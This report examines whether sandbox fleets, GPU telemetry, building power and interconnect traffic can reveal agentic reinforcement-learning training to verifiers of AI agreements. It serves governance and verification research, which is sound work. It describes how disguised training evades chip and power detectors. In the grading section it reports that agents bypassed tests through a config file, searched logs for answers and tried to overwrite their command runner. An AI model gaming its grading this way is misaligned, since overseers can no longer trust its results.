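# Sandboxed Code Execution as a Sign of AI Agent Training

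## How AI agents are trained, and why anyone would want to detect it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, running code or operating software. Developers train this ability largely through agentic reinforcement learning, in which they run a model on thousands of tasks in software environments, score its attempts, and update it based on the scores. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container (a set of files and processes separated from the rest of the machine) or a small virtual machine.

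The model runs on accelerator chips (GPUs), while the sandboxes mostly run on ordinary processors (CPUs), often in separate servers. So agent training leaves processes on CPU machines, traffic between those machines and the GPU servers, and records in storage, where other kinds of AI training leave few or no traces. Someone monitoring a data center might use these traces as a marker, meaning a sign that makes agent training more likely without necessarily proving it. Nobody seems to have published a detector based on such traces, so the evidence comes from operators' accounts of their own systems and from research on verifying agreements about AI.

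### One task from start to finish

Fixing a software bug is a typical training task. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes its models and training software openly, used such tasks to train a model with 106 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes the set-up. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub) and a sandbox that holds a copy of the project's code. The model has tools for editing files and for running commands in Bash, the standard Linux command line.

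Suppose a bug report describes a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The model might output a command that searches the code for the date function and get back the matching lines. It might then output another command that reproduces the crash, edit the function, and run the program again, continuing for at most 200 turns. Then it calls a submit tool, and the project's own test suite runs. The attempt succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass.

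In this exchange, the model only generates text, on GPUs, and some of that text is a command. Surrounding software passes the command to the sandbox, where a CPU executes it, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The sandbox stays alive for the whole attempt, even though it does nothing while the model generates, because edited files and installed packages have to persist from one command to the next. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026), an account of the sandbox platform at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes three phases: a setup phase that prepares the code and tools, a long middle phase of short CPU bursts with idle gaps between them, and a test phase in which demand can briefly rise again. It also shows why the isolation matters, with the example of an agent that crashed the core of an operating system just by running a text search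 over every file it could reach.

### The training loop

One attempt at one task is a rollout. Its stored record, with the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, is a trajectory. Training repeats the following cycle, often hundreds of times:

1. A group of GPUs called the generator runs the current model and produces the next step of each rollout. In computing terms this is inference, the same work as answering a customer's question.
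2. Sandboxes, mostly on CPU servers, execute the commands and return the results. Steps 1 and 2 alternate until the model submits its work or runs out of turns.
3. Software grades the finished rollout. For code this usually means running tests, which is again CPU work. For tasks such as writing, a second language model may act as judge, and then grading needs GPUs too.
4. Another group of GPUs, the learner, takes the trajectories and their scores and computes an update to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.
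5. The new weights go back to the generator, and the next rollouts use them.

In Prime Intellect's system, a small coordinating program running on a CPU collects finished rollouts, packs them into batches for the learner and relays the new weights to the generator.

The cycle needs so many attempts because of how scores become an update. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the method most common in open-source work. The generator makes a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16, for the same task. Each rollout then gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts fix the bug, and a fix scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. The learner then makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and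 the others less likely.

If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, on average 55% of the problems were so easy that every attempt passed. Operators therefore pick tasks of medium difficulty and run many attempts at each. Senghaas and colleagues used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts per update, though some of those were for mathematics and science questions that didn't use a sandbox. A single job at DeepSeek can request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

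The learner often uses fewer GPUs than the generator. In Prime Intellect's run, the generator used 44 of the 60 eight-GPU servers, so nearly three quarters of the GPUs were doing inference. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of generator to learner GPUs ranged from 3:1 to 1:2.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model first acquires its general knowledge of language, has no such cycle. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the model better predicts each next piece of a fixed body of text. Because the text supplies the right answers, the training signal exists before the run begins. Data go from storage to the GPUs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results, and nothing has to execute commands that the model wrote. In reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues point out, the dataset supplies only the prompts, and the system has to produce the signal itself.

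Pretraining and agent training can also happen at different times and be done by different developers. Prime Intellect built its model from a base model that another developer, Z.ai, had pretrained. It trained that model further on recorded examples of good answers and tool use, then began reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore train an agent without running the huge pretraining job that most people picture when they think of detecting AI development.

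### Synchronous and asynchronous training

Early systems ran the numbered cycle above strictly in sequence, an approach called synchronous training. The generator produces a batch of rollouts with one version of the weights and then stops. The learner computes the next version, and the generator loads it and starts a new batch. One of the two is always waiting for the other. The batch is also not complete until its slowest rollout finishes, and agent rollouts vary enormously in length. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, a single rollout took 7,500 seconds, a little over two hours.

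Asynchronous training generates rollouts and updates the model's weights at the same time. In its simplest form, the generator keeps using the old weights while the learner computes new ones. Senghaas and colleagues also replaced each group of rollouts as soon as it finished, which kept the number in progress constant. When new weights were ready, the generator paused briefly, loaded them and continued the same unfinished rollouts, so a trajectory could start with one version of the model and end with a version several updates later. One training step took about 1,500 seconds with this arrangement and more than twice as long without the mid-rollout updates.

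The drawback is that the learner trains on rollouts from an older version of the model, and too much of this staleness can destabilize training. Operators therefore set a limit and discard rollouts that exceed it. Prime Intellect discarded any rollout produced by more than eight successive versions of the model, and Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of 16 steps in two of their runs.

Overlapping generation with training doesn't eliminate waiting either. Chen and colleagues found that the learner sat idle for 30% of the time in one run and 74% in another, because the generator couldn't supply usable rollouts fast enough. In the 30% run, the system also discarded 60% of the rollouts it started. Most of the activity in these runs was in generation, where the sandboxes are. In the 74% run, the weight updates that legally or politically make something "training" took up a minority of the learner's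 time.

An outside observer should see sandbox activity rise and fall between updates in a synchronous run. In an asynchronous run, that pattern should be faint or absent, because rollouts start and finish continuously. This is an inference from how the two schemes work, and I/O measurements from a particular site could well complicate it.

DeepSeek has further separated its sandboxes from its GPUs. Its GPU training jobs are routinely interrupted when their machines are reassigned to other work. These interruptions used to shut down the program steering each rollout but not the sandbox, and the system had to reconstruct the rollout from a log. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, that program runs on the sandbox platform instead. Huang and colleagues report that an unfinished rollout now stays paused until the GPU job reconnects. At such a site, evidence of a training run can remain on the CPU servers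 while the run has no GPUs.

### Rules that would depend on the kind of training

Agents are a mainstream product. Chen and colleagues estimate that the six largest coding assistants were together earning more than $30 billion a year in June 2026, and they attribute a major part of such systems' skill to reinforcement learning. Interest in detecting agent training comes mostly from people who think some agent development should stop, or at least slow down, while other AI development continues.

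Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of these properties can count as "Tool AI", which Aguirre wants to encourage. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general system that is passive because it only answers questions. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they answer for harm whether or not they were at fault, while weak, narrow or passive systems could be exempt. Hard caps on computation would back up the liability rules, starting at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode the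 institute released in May 2026, Aguirre again argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control.

The caps apply to the amount of computation, whether it goes into predicting text or practicing autonomous work. The exemption for passive systems therefore depends on the developer's own case, and a regulator who distrusts the developer would want a way to check it. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Agent training is an obvious place to look for that conversion, but if the conversion is easy, the training run could be small and leave little evidence.

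Other papers propose different limits. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes maximum "agency levels", modeled on emission standards, beyond which development or deployment would have to stop. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face object to systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control.

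A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is stricter and more specific about enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, while leaving room for narrow applications. Monitors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Agentic reinforcement learning is hard to classify this way. Most of Prime Intellect's GPUs were running a model, but that model changed about every 25 minutes.

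None of these proposals asks for a ban on agentic reinforcement learning, and none mentions watching sandboxes. The 28 verification methods in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which range from whistleblowers to automated code review, don't include it either. Scher warns that most realistic restrictions on AI research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity alone. Scher also floats a 5% cap on computer code in a model's training data. Inspectors could check a pretraining dataset against this cap before the run starts, but agent training generates much of its data during the run.

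When regulators have access to a finished model, testing it for autonomy is probably better than examining how it was trained. But regulators can't test a model that its developer keeps secret, as Scher notes, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Evidence from the data center would matter most in those cases.

The question is whether traces outside the accelerators reveal agent training, and to whom. Showing that sandboxes exist is not enough, because a site may run them for reasons unrelated to AI, and a language model may use them without being trained. According to Huang and colleagues, periodic evaluation follows nearly the same path as training, except that the trajectories are used to measure the model, never to update it. The activity becomes training only when trajectories reach a learner and new weights come back. The operator, which runs the data center,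 can look up whether this happens. The verifier, which checks what the operator runs, may have anything from the operator's complete logs to a rough estimate of the site's electricity use.

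## What chip and power monitoring can detect

To try to tell training from other workloads, a verifier could measure the GPUs themselves or the electricity flowing into the building, which is simpler than watching sandboxes. Sandbox evidence is worth collecting only if it adds something to these methods, and they improved quickly in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Four studies between June and November supplied such numbers. Their detectors work well on the kinds of training they tested, but none of the studies tested reinforcement learning.

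### Signs of training on a single chip

When a model answers a question, the GPU runs forward passes, which process text to get a prediction. Training adds two phases. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, the GPU computes gradients that show how to change each weight to improve the result. The optimizer update then applies the gradients to the weights. For the same amount of text, training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can spread that energy out over time but can't avoid using it without giving up the training.

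Rahman and Tajdari built a detector from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. Taking these readings once a second doesn't slow the chip or reveal anything about the model's weights or data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to 30-second windows of the readings.

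The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it without data from one GPU model, it was still more than 99% accurate on that model. The false alarms would be a problem at a large site, though. If the rate held at a site with 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, about 300 of them would trigger an alarm in any given window. A verifier would have to look for alarms that persist or that cover many GPUs at once.

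Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier to catch it. The classifier detected every disguise in its fitting data. Its detection rate on other types of disguise averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including "white-box" disguises, which they designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. On new white-box disguises alone, detection ranged from 43% to 87%. When disguised training ran across several GPUs, the classifier detected it at least 99.6% of the time. That is encouraging because serious agent training uses many GPUs, but none of their tests went beyond a single server with eight.

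These readings come from software on the operator's machines, so the operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant hardware that has not yet been built. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and sampling it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its fitting data.

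The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to be the bottleneck in this phase, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. They tried four ways of disguising training and detected three of them at least 99% of the time. They detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% after adding a rule to check specifically for the dip.

Both of these classifiers need examples of training to learn from. In a later study on the same type of chip, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson recorded only the work an operator had declared, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor flagged anything that didn't resemble those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with hidden training and detected all 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test, typically within three seconds.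 Over 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm, partly because it raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look abnormal.

The weak point of this method is the reference recording. If it is incomplete or corrupt, the monitor can miss all hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. Kimpson found that testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all. The study tested only one GPU and one small model, with 168 million parameters.

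### The once-a-second rhythm of a training run

Chip readings and cable probes require access to every GPU. A power meter on the building's supply is much less intrusive, and the verifier can own it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies what such a meter could detect.

In a large training run, each GPU processes its own share of the data, and then all of them combine their gradients before starting the next iteration. Each GPU's power draw is high while it computes and drops by about 30% while it communicates. Because the GPUs do this in sync, the whole run's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Ordinary inference isn't synchronized this way, since requests arrive and finish at different times.

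The rhythm's frequency wanders over seconds to hours because one overheating GPU or congested cable slows down the entire run. As a result, the obvious test of looking for a peak at one fixed frequency often fails. In simulations, this test caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, called a Viterbi tracker. It cuts a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, it measures how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the typical one, on a logarithmic scale. It then searches for the best path through the pieces, choosing one frequency in each. The path's score is

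(sum of the contrasts along the path − number of steps between neighboring frequencies) ÷ number of pieces.

A real rhythm that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path can follow it with only small penalties. Random noise may have a strong peak in every piece, but the peaks are far apart, and each jump between them lowers the score.

With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm varied. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of those runs. In a small-scale experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computation.

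These results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues took the training side of the simulation from a published model of data-center power that is based on real measurements. They built the inference side themselves and haven't checked it against recordings. The 96% is a prediction until someone tests it with a fast meter on a real site with a known workload.

They also warn that the tracker detects a periodic schedule, whether or not training produces it. Offline batch inference, such as bulk evaluation of a model, processes a large stock of requests with no customer waiting. It may run in synchronized, repeating passes and so resemble training. When they simulated inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, all three of their decision rules classified every recording as training.

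### Why agent training fits these detectors poorly

Rahman and Tajdari's list of their 867 training runs includes supervised training, large models split across several GPUs, fine-tuning, and 421 disguised runs, but no reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ordinary fine-tuning and two variants of it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training and fine-tuning, and Kimpson's later recordings contain no reinforcement learning either. So nobody has shown whether these detectors work on agent training. The claims about agent training that follow are inferred from how the systems operate.

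Most of the GPUs in an agent training run may be generators, as they were in Prime Intellect's run. A chip classifier that correctly labeled the generators "inference" would miss most of such a run. Kimpson's method might also miss them if the operator had declared inference, because their work could match the recordings. But it might flag them, since an agent that reads long files and waits for commands to finish loads a GPU differently from a customer asking short questions.

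The chips that generate rollouts could make an agent training run either harder or easier to detect at the building's power meter. In an asynchronous run, rollouts start and stop at different times and pause whenever a sandbox executes a command, so their combined power use probably looks like that of ordinary serving. A synchronous run launches its rollouts in large batches, which is closer to the offline batch inference that Kimpson and colleagues warn about. The run's inference might then trigger an alarm, but a verifier used to dismissing batch inference as a harmless false alarm would dismiss this too.

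The learner's irregular schedule is a further problem for monitoring. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service of the same name, which creates sandboxes for agent training, and covers 122 production runs that used it to train coding agents in October. In three groups of these runs, the learner spent 65%, 74% and 78% of its time waiting for training data. In a separate controlled experiment, the learner's steps were about 160 seconds apart on average, but 41% of them involved no waiting.

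The Viterbi tracker searches only for rhythms that repeat about every three seconds or faster, and Amazon's steps are roughly fifty times slower than that. A learner probably also has a faster rhythm within each step, as its GPUs work through the batch in smaller portions and exchange results. But this rhythm would come in bursts with long gaps between them, and the tracker's score is an average over five minutes. Finding out whether the bursts are enough for the tracker to detect would require a power recording from a real learner, which none of these studies has.

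Kimpson and colleagues restrict their claims to "synchronous" training, by which they mean that GPUs compute and communicate in step with each other. The learner GPUs in an asynchronous system can still do that, so the restriction doesn't necessarily exclude the asynchronous systems that agent developers prefer. The learner also doesn't need to dominate the site's power use. In the simulations, the tracker still found the main run when its share of the power fell to 20%, although smaller training jobs used the rest, and generators might produce more noise. A learner can still be too small to detect. Most of Amazon's runs used eight GPUs for the learner, and their rhythm would be lost in a building with 10,000 GPUs.

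Measurements on individual chips should cope better with an irregular schedule because they don't depend on a long, steady rhythm, but there is a gap in the testing. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's data contains a complete optimizer update, and Kimpson counted a five-second window as training only if it contained a complete step. When updates are minutes apart, most windows on a learner would contain neither a complete update nor a complete step. A monitor that runs continuously would still record the update, but how it would label the long stretches of gradient computation beforehand is an open question.

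### Gradients and weights still have to move

The learner has to compute gradients from the training data, however that data was produced. A detector with access to the learner's GPUs would probably identify this as training, since the backward pass and the optimizer update are the same operations that the detectors pick up in fine-tuning. The new weights then have to be sent to the generators, and a verifier could also measure this transfer.

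Some researchers have proposed interconnect limits, which cap how fast groups of GPUs can exchange data, to allow inference while blocking large-scale training. In training, the copies of a model have to combine their gradients at every step, while copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients come to about 1.3 terabytes per step. With one step every ten seconds, each server group would send and receive on the order of 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 GPUs that only serves the model produces perhaps 1.4 megabytes of text a second.

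Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a prototype with two servers and four GPUs. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, and inference about 10 kilobytes. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. A training method that communicates only rarely cut the total traffic by a factor of about 100 but still produced bursts far above this limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin doubt that the proposed limit on data transfer would constrain reinforcement learning, which they describe as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training, but they did not test this. A rough calculation suggests that the limit could be more restrictive than they expect. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of Prime Intellect's 106-billion-parameter model takes up 212 gigabytes. The model is updated about every 25 minutes. If each update required sending a full copy, every group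 of generators that held the model would receive an average of about 140 megabytes a second, or 140 times the proposed limit. Under the limit, sending one copy to a group would take about two and a half days. A developer could avoid this by sending much less than the full weights, and some common training methods change only a small fraction of them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count such methods as another unsolved problem.

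A limit applies only to traffic between groups of GPUs, so where the verifier draws the group boundaries also matters. Most of Amazon's runs used 16 GPUs in total, so the learner and generators would fit within a single group of 72, and the weights would never cross a monitored link.

Ordinary inference also causes large transfers, because a server has to load the model before it can answer requests. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading exceeded the limit, and they suggest, among other fixes, making exceptions for infrequent bursts. Weight delivery in agent training is a similar one-way transfer, but it repeats with every update, which would mean nearly 60 deliveries a day on Prime Intellect's schedule. A verifier who counted bursts could therefore notice a difference, but couldn't tell from the count whether the weights had changed or the operator was just restarting its servers. The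 prototype's measurements are also easy to fake, because its software runs on the operator's own machines.

If all of this worked perfectly at Prime Intellect's site, the chip monitors would show 128 GPUs training a model and 352 running one. A rule that counted only computation labeled as training would leave out the 352. The network data could link the two groups, but the gradients would probably look much the same whether the model was trained by fixing software in sandboxes or trained on recorded answers.

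The commands that the model runs in its sandboxes don't appear in GPU readings. Rahman and Tajdari found this blind spot by accident when they checked a desktop computer's GPU readings against a power meter at the wall socket. For ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU reported. For some jobs that kept the CPU busy, the difference was 180 to 230 watts.

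## The sandbox fleet behind an agent training run

Most of the CPU work that GPU readings miss in agent training happens in the sandbox fleet, meaning all the sandboxes and host machines that serve a training run or a site. Two operators have published detailed measurements of their fleets. Huang and colleagues described DSec, DeepSeek's platform, in September 2026, and Yan and colleagues described Sandman, Amazon's service, that October. Both teams wanted sandboxes to start quickly and run reliably and were not thinking about verification, but their measurements are useful for it because they cover real training work.

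### From request to removal

Before the model can look at the code of the calendar program that crashes on 29 February, the training software has to request a sandbox. At DeepSeek, the request specifies the type of isolation, the environment image (the stored file system the sandbox starts from), limits on processors and memory, how long the sandbox may sit idle, and which outside services it may contact. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the sandbox may use four processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, sit idle for five minutes, and access the public library of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript.

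The request goes to the orchestrator, the software that creates, places and deletes sandboxes across machines. DeepSeek's orchestrator checks that the requester has permission, excludes machines that are unhealthy or lack the required hardware, picks a few of the rest at random, and chooses the least loaded of those. That machine then checks its own spare capacity and can still reject the request.

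Sandman runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing containers on a cluster. When Yan and colleagues created 1,000 sandboxes with the default placement, Kubernetes put them on 72 machines, with up to 65 on a single machine, and 254 sandboxes failed to get a network address on the first try. None failed when the sandboxes were spread over 375 machines, with at most three on each. They ran this comparison only once, on a cluster with other users, but Sandman now spreads its sandboxes by default. Since both operators spread sandboxes widely, a verifier inspecting a random tenth of the host machines should see roughly a tenth of any large batch.

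The host machine then starts the sandbox from its image, which contains an operating system, the calendar project's code and the libraries it needs. This usually takes seconds. In one set of Amazon's records, the median was 4.1 seconds when the machine already had a copy of the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download one. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Huawei framework for training coding agents, reports that across 3,699 training attempts, setting up the sandbox took a median of 7.7 seconds, but more than four and a half minutes in the slowest 1% of cases.

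The middle phase, in which the model works on the bug, takes up most of the sandbox's lifetime. Du and colleagues found that it took 840 of the 920 seconds in an average attempt. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled from two groups of runs, waiting for the model took up 74% to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. Sandman itself adds very little delay, with a command that does nothing completing in a median of 2 milliseconds.

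When the model submits its fix, the tests begin. Du and colleagues run them in the sandbox where the agent worked, after restoring the parts of the project's history that they hid from the agent. Amazon's training software instead extracts a patch, which is a list of the agent's changes to the code, applies it in a new sandbox started from the same image, and runs the tests there. This discards everything else the agent did to its environment, which matters because agents do interfere with grading. An earlier agent at Amazon used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and agents at DeepSeek searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to overwrite the command-line program that runs their commands.

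Grading sandboxes make up most of Amazon's total. Across the four groups of runs that Yan and colleagues studied, about 1.24 million sandboxes served rollouts and 1.89 million served grading, because some rollouts went through more than one round of tests. That is about two and a half sandboxes per rollout, so an observer who assumed one per rollout would overestimate the number of rollouts by that factor. Grading sandboxes also behave differently, since they run tests instead of waiting for a model. Du and colleagues measured a median of 4.1 seconds for the grading stage, though the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes.

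Finally, the training software releases the sandbox and the orchestrator deletes it. If the training software crashes or fails to release it, DSec deletes the sandbox when its time limit expires. At DeepSeek, containers lasted a median of 17.4 minutes and microVMs (small virtual machines with stronger isolation) 15.5 minutes. The longest-lasting 1% of each ran for more than three hours.

Sandboxes can go undeleted in large numbers. If a program gives up on a request after the orchestrator has accepted it, the sandbox may still start with nothing waiting to use it. In a stress test of Sandman before its developers fixed this problem, live sandboxes outnumbered agent slots by at least 4,181 at the peak.

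### Where the control loop runs

The agent's control loop is the program that passes commands and results between the model and the sandbox. At Amazon, it runs within the training job and the sandbox only carries out commands. Du and colleagues put it inside the sandbox because their framework trains models within existing, unmodified coding products such as Claude Code. The sandbox then contacts the model, rather than the other way round.

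DeepSeek moved the loop out of the GPU job with DeepSeek-V4.1. It now splits each rollout into two parts on the sandbox platform. An agent sandbox contains the agent software and its tools, and a worker container manages that sandbox. Together they hold the complete state of the rollout.

When the GPU job is interrupted, the training software sends all of its sandboxes a pause request so that they don't occupy memory while idle. DSec freezes a container's processes and moves their memory to disk, while for a microVM it saves a snapshot and shuts down the running process. The next command resumes the sandbox. On the host machines, this should look like thousands of sandboxes going idle together, releasing memory without being deleted, and later resuming. Like DeepSeek, the Chinese company Moonshot preserves unfinished rollouts. *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report on a model with 2.8 trillion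 parameters, lists "persistent rollout and sandbox states" among its advances in training infrastructure.

### The size of the fleets

The following figures come from Huang and colleagues and from Yan and colleagues. The table describes one of the several DSec units that DeepSeek operates.

| | DSec, one unit | Sandman |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Training, evaluation and building new environments | Mainly 122 training runs for coding agents |
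| Sandboxes created | About 3 million a day | 3.13 million in two weeks |
| Host machines | About 160, with 30,000 cores and 250 terabytes of memory in total | 378, each with 96 virtual processors, shared with other work |
| Most live at once | About 380,000 | 11,858 |
| Fastest creation | More than 5,000 a second | 132 requests in one second |

Amazon reached Sandman's peak of 11,858 in a later scale-up, using sandboxes with only a tenth of a processor and 128 megabytes of memory each. But the sandboxes in the 122 training runs normally reserved two processors and 8 gigabytes. These runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each, and most used only 16 GPUs. In three of the four groups, Yan and colleagues estimate 3.3 to 3.75 hours of sandbox time for every GPU-hour, so on average three or four rollouts were running per GPU.

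Other operators report similar scales in less detail. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report that their company uses millions of sandboxes a day for agent training alone. The video company Kuaishou runs tens of thousands at once, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter account of the technical report, gives a total of 51 million microVM sandboxes for Kimi K3. One DSec unit would take about 17 days to create that many at its usual rate.

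The number of sandboxes is a poor guide to the amount of hardware behind them. At peak, DSec machines host an average of nearly 2,400 sandboxes each, or about 13 per processor core, with about 0.66 gigabytes of physical memory available to each sandbox. One common Amazon machine type holds only 21 standard sandboxes. At that density, 380,000 sandboxes would need about 18,000 machines instead of 160.

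The difference comes mainly from overcommitment, which means promising sandboxes more resources in total than the machine has. DeepSeek can do this because about 90% of its sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested. Amazon reserves the full amount for each sandbox, used or not. Yan and colleagues found that a sample of 198 sandboxes used, on average, 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they requested.

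These policies produce opposite readings on the host machines. If the sample's average holds, 21 of Amazon's sandboxes keep fewer than 5 of a machine's 96 virtual processors busy, yet the machine has no memory left to reserve for another sandbox. DeepSeek runs so many sandboxes that its cluster is near full utilization, according to Huang and colleagues. The sandboxes' low processor use therefore shows up in measurements of each sandbox, but not necessarily in measurements of the whole machine.

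Between commands, the processor is idle, but the calendar project's files, the libraries loaded to run it and any service the agent started all stay in memory. At DeepSeek, this retained memory limits how many sandboxes a machine can host. At Amazon, the limit comes from reserved memory, most of which the sandboxes never use. "High memory, low processor use" is accurate in both cases, but at Amazon it describes the orchestrator's reservations far better than the machine's actual memory use.

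### How many sandboxes are live at an average moment

A verifier who visits a site might find 380,000 live sandboxes or only a small fraction of that. Little's law, a standard result from the theory of queues, relates the average number to two quantities that an orchestrator would normally record:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of live sandboxes, λ is the average number created per second, and W is their average lifetime in seconds. The law also holds for irregular arrivals if the averages cover a long enough period.

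One DSec unit creates about 3 million sandboxes a day. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives λ ≈ 34.7 per second. Using the median lifetime of a container, 17.4 minutes or 1,044 seconds, as a first estimate of W gives

L ≈ 34.7 × 1,044 ≈ 36,000.

With the microVM median of 15.5 minutes, the result is about 32,000. The observed peak of 380,000 is more than ten times as large.

Part of the gap comes from using the median lifetime. Little's law needs the mean, and a few sandboxes that last for hours pull the mean well above the median. Huang and colleagues give the median and the 99th percentile, which is over three hours. If lifetimes follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for durations with a long upper tail, and the 99th percentile is exactly three hours, the mean is about 29 minutes and L rises to about 60,000. The peak is still more than six times that.

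Long-lived sandboxes can't plausibly account for the rest. For the average to equal the peak, the mean lifetime would have to be 380,000 ÷ 34.7 ≈ 10,900 seconds, or about three hours. Even if 99% of sandboxes lived for half an hour on average, the other 1% would have to average more than ten days.

Bursts explain the peak much better, because the law gives an average over the whole day and the peak is a single moment. Twelve of DeepSeek's largest jobs, at 32,000 sandboxes each, would together have 384,000 live sandboxes, enough to explain the peak without the tail. DSec can create that many in under a minute and a half, and they would be an eighth of the day's total. If no new ones replaced them, about half would be gone after about 15 minutes.

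This calculation is rough because the lifetimes come from a one-week sample in early 2026, while the daily total and the peak may describe other periods. The peak would also be higher if the count includes paused sandboxes. But the gap is large enough to affect how a verifier should work. A verifier who visited at a random moment would probably find tens of thousands of sandboxes at a site that sometimes runs hundreds of thousands. Creation and deletion records covering several days would be far more informative than a single count.

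### Bursts, idle sandboxes and repeated phases

DSec already counts the running sandboxes on each machine, for each user and for each task. Someone with such records and measurements of processor and memory use would see a training run's sandboxes appear in bursts, then sit mostly idle while holding memory, with the same sequence of setup, intermittent commands and tests repeated thousands of times. Evaluation produces these features too, and several of them depend on choices operators make for convenience.

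The most conspicuous feature is bursts of sandbox creation. DSec's fastest creation rate is more than 140 times its daily average. One group of runs at Amazon averaged 1.8 creations a second, but its busiest second had 132 requests, about 70 times as many, because two runs started together. After the start, activity in an asynchronous run should level off. In two of Du and colleagues' asynchronous runs, the median share of idle rollout slots was zero.

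A synchronous batch looks different because it can stall while the system waits for the slowest rollouts. Du and colleagues found 31 such stalls in a separate job that used the same sandboxes to test the difficulty of tasks. The median stall lasted 39 minutes and the longest lasted more than two hours. This supports the expectation that sandbox activity rises and falls in synchronous training, although the job didn't train a model.

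Operators also have reasons to spread out bursts of sandbox creation. An evaluation at Amazon created sandboxes so fast that it disrupted the cluster's other jobs. Sandman now limits each client process to 20 creations a second, so a single process needs ten minutes to start 12,000 sandboxes. The burst of 132 requests happened before this limit. Sandman can also create sandboxes before rollouts need them. An operator who adopted either measure would weaken this marker without intending to hide anything.

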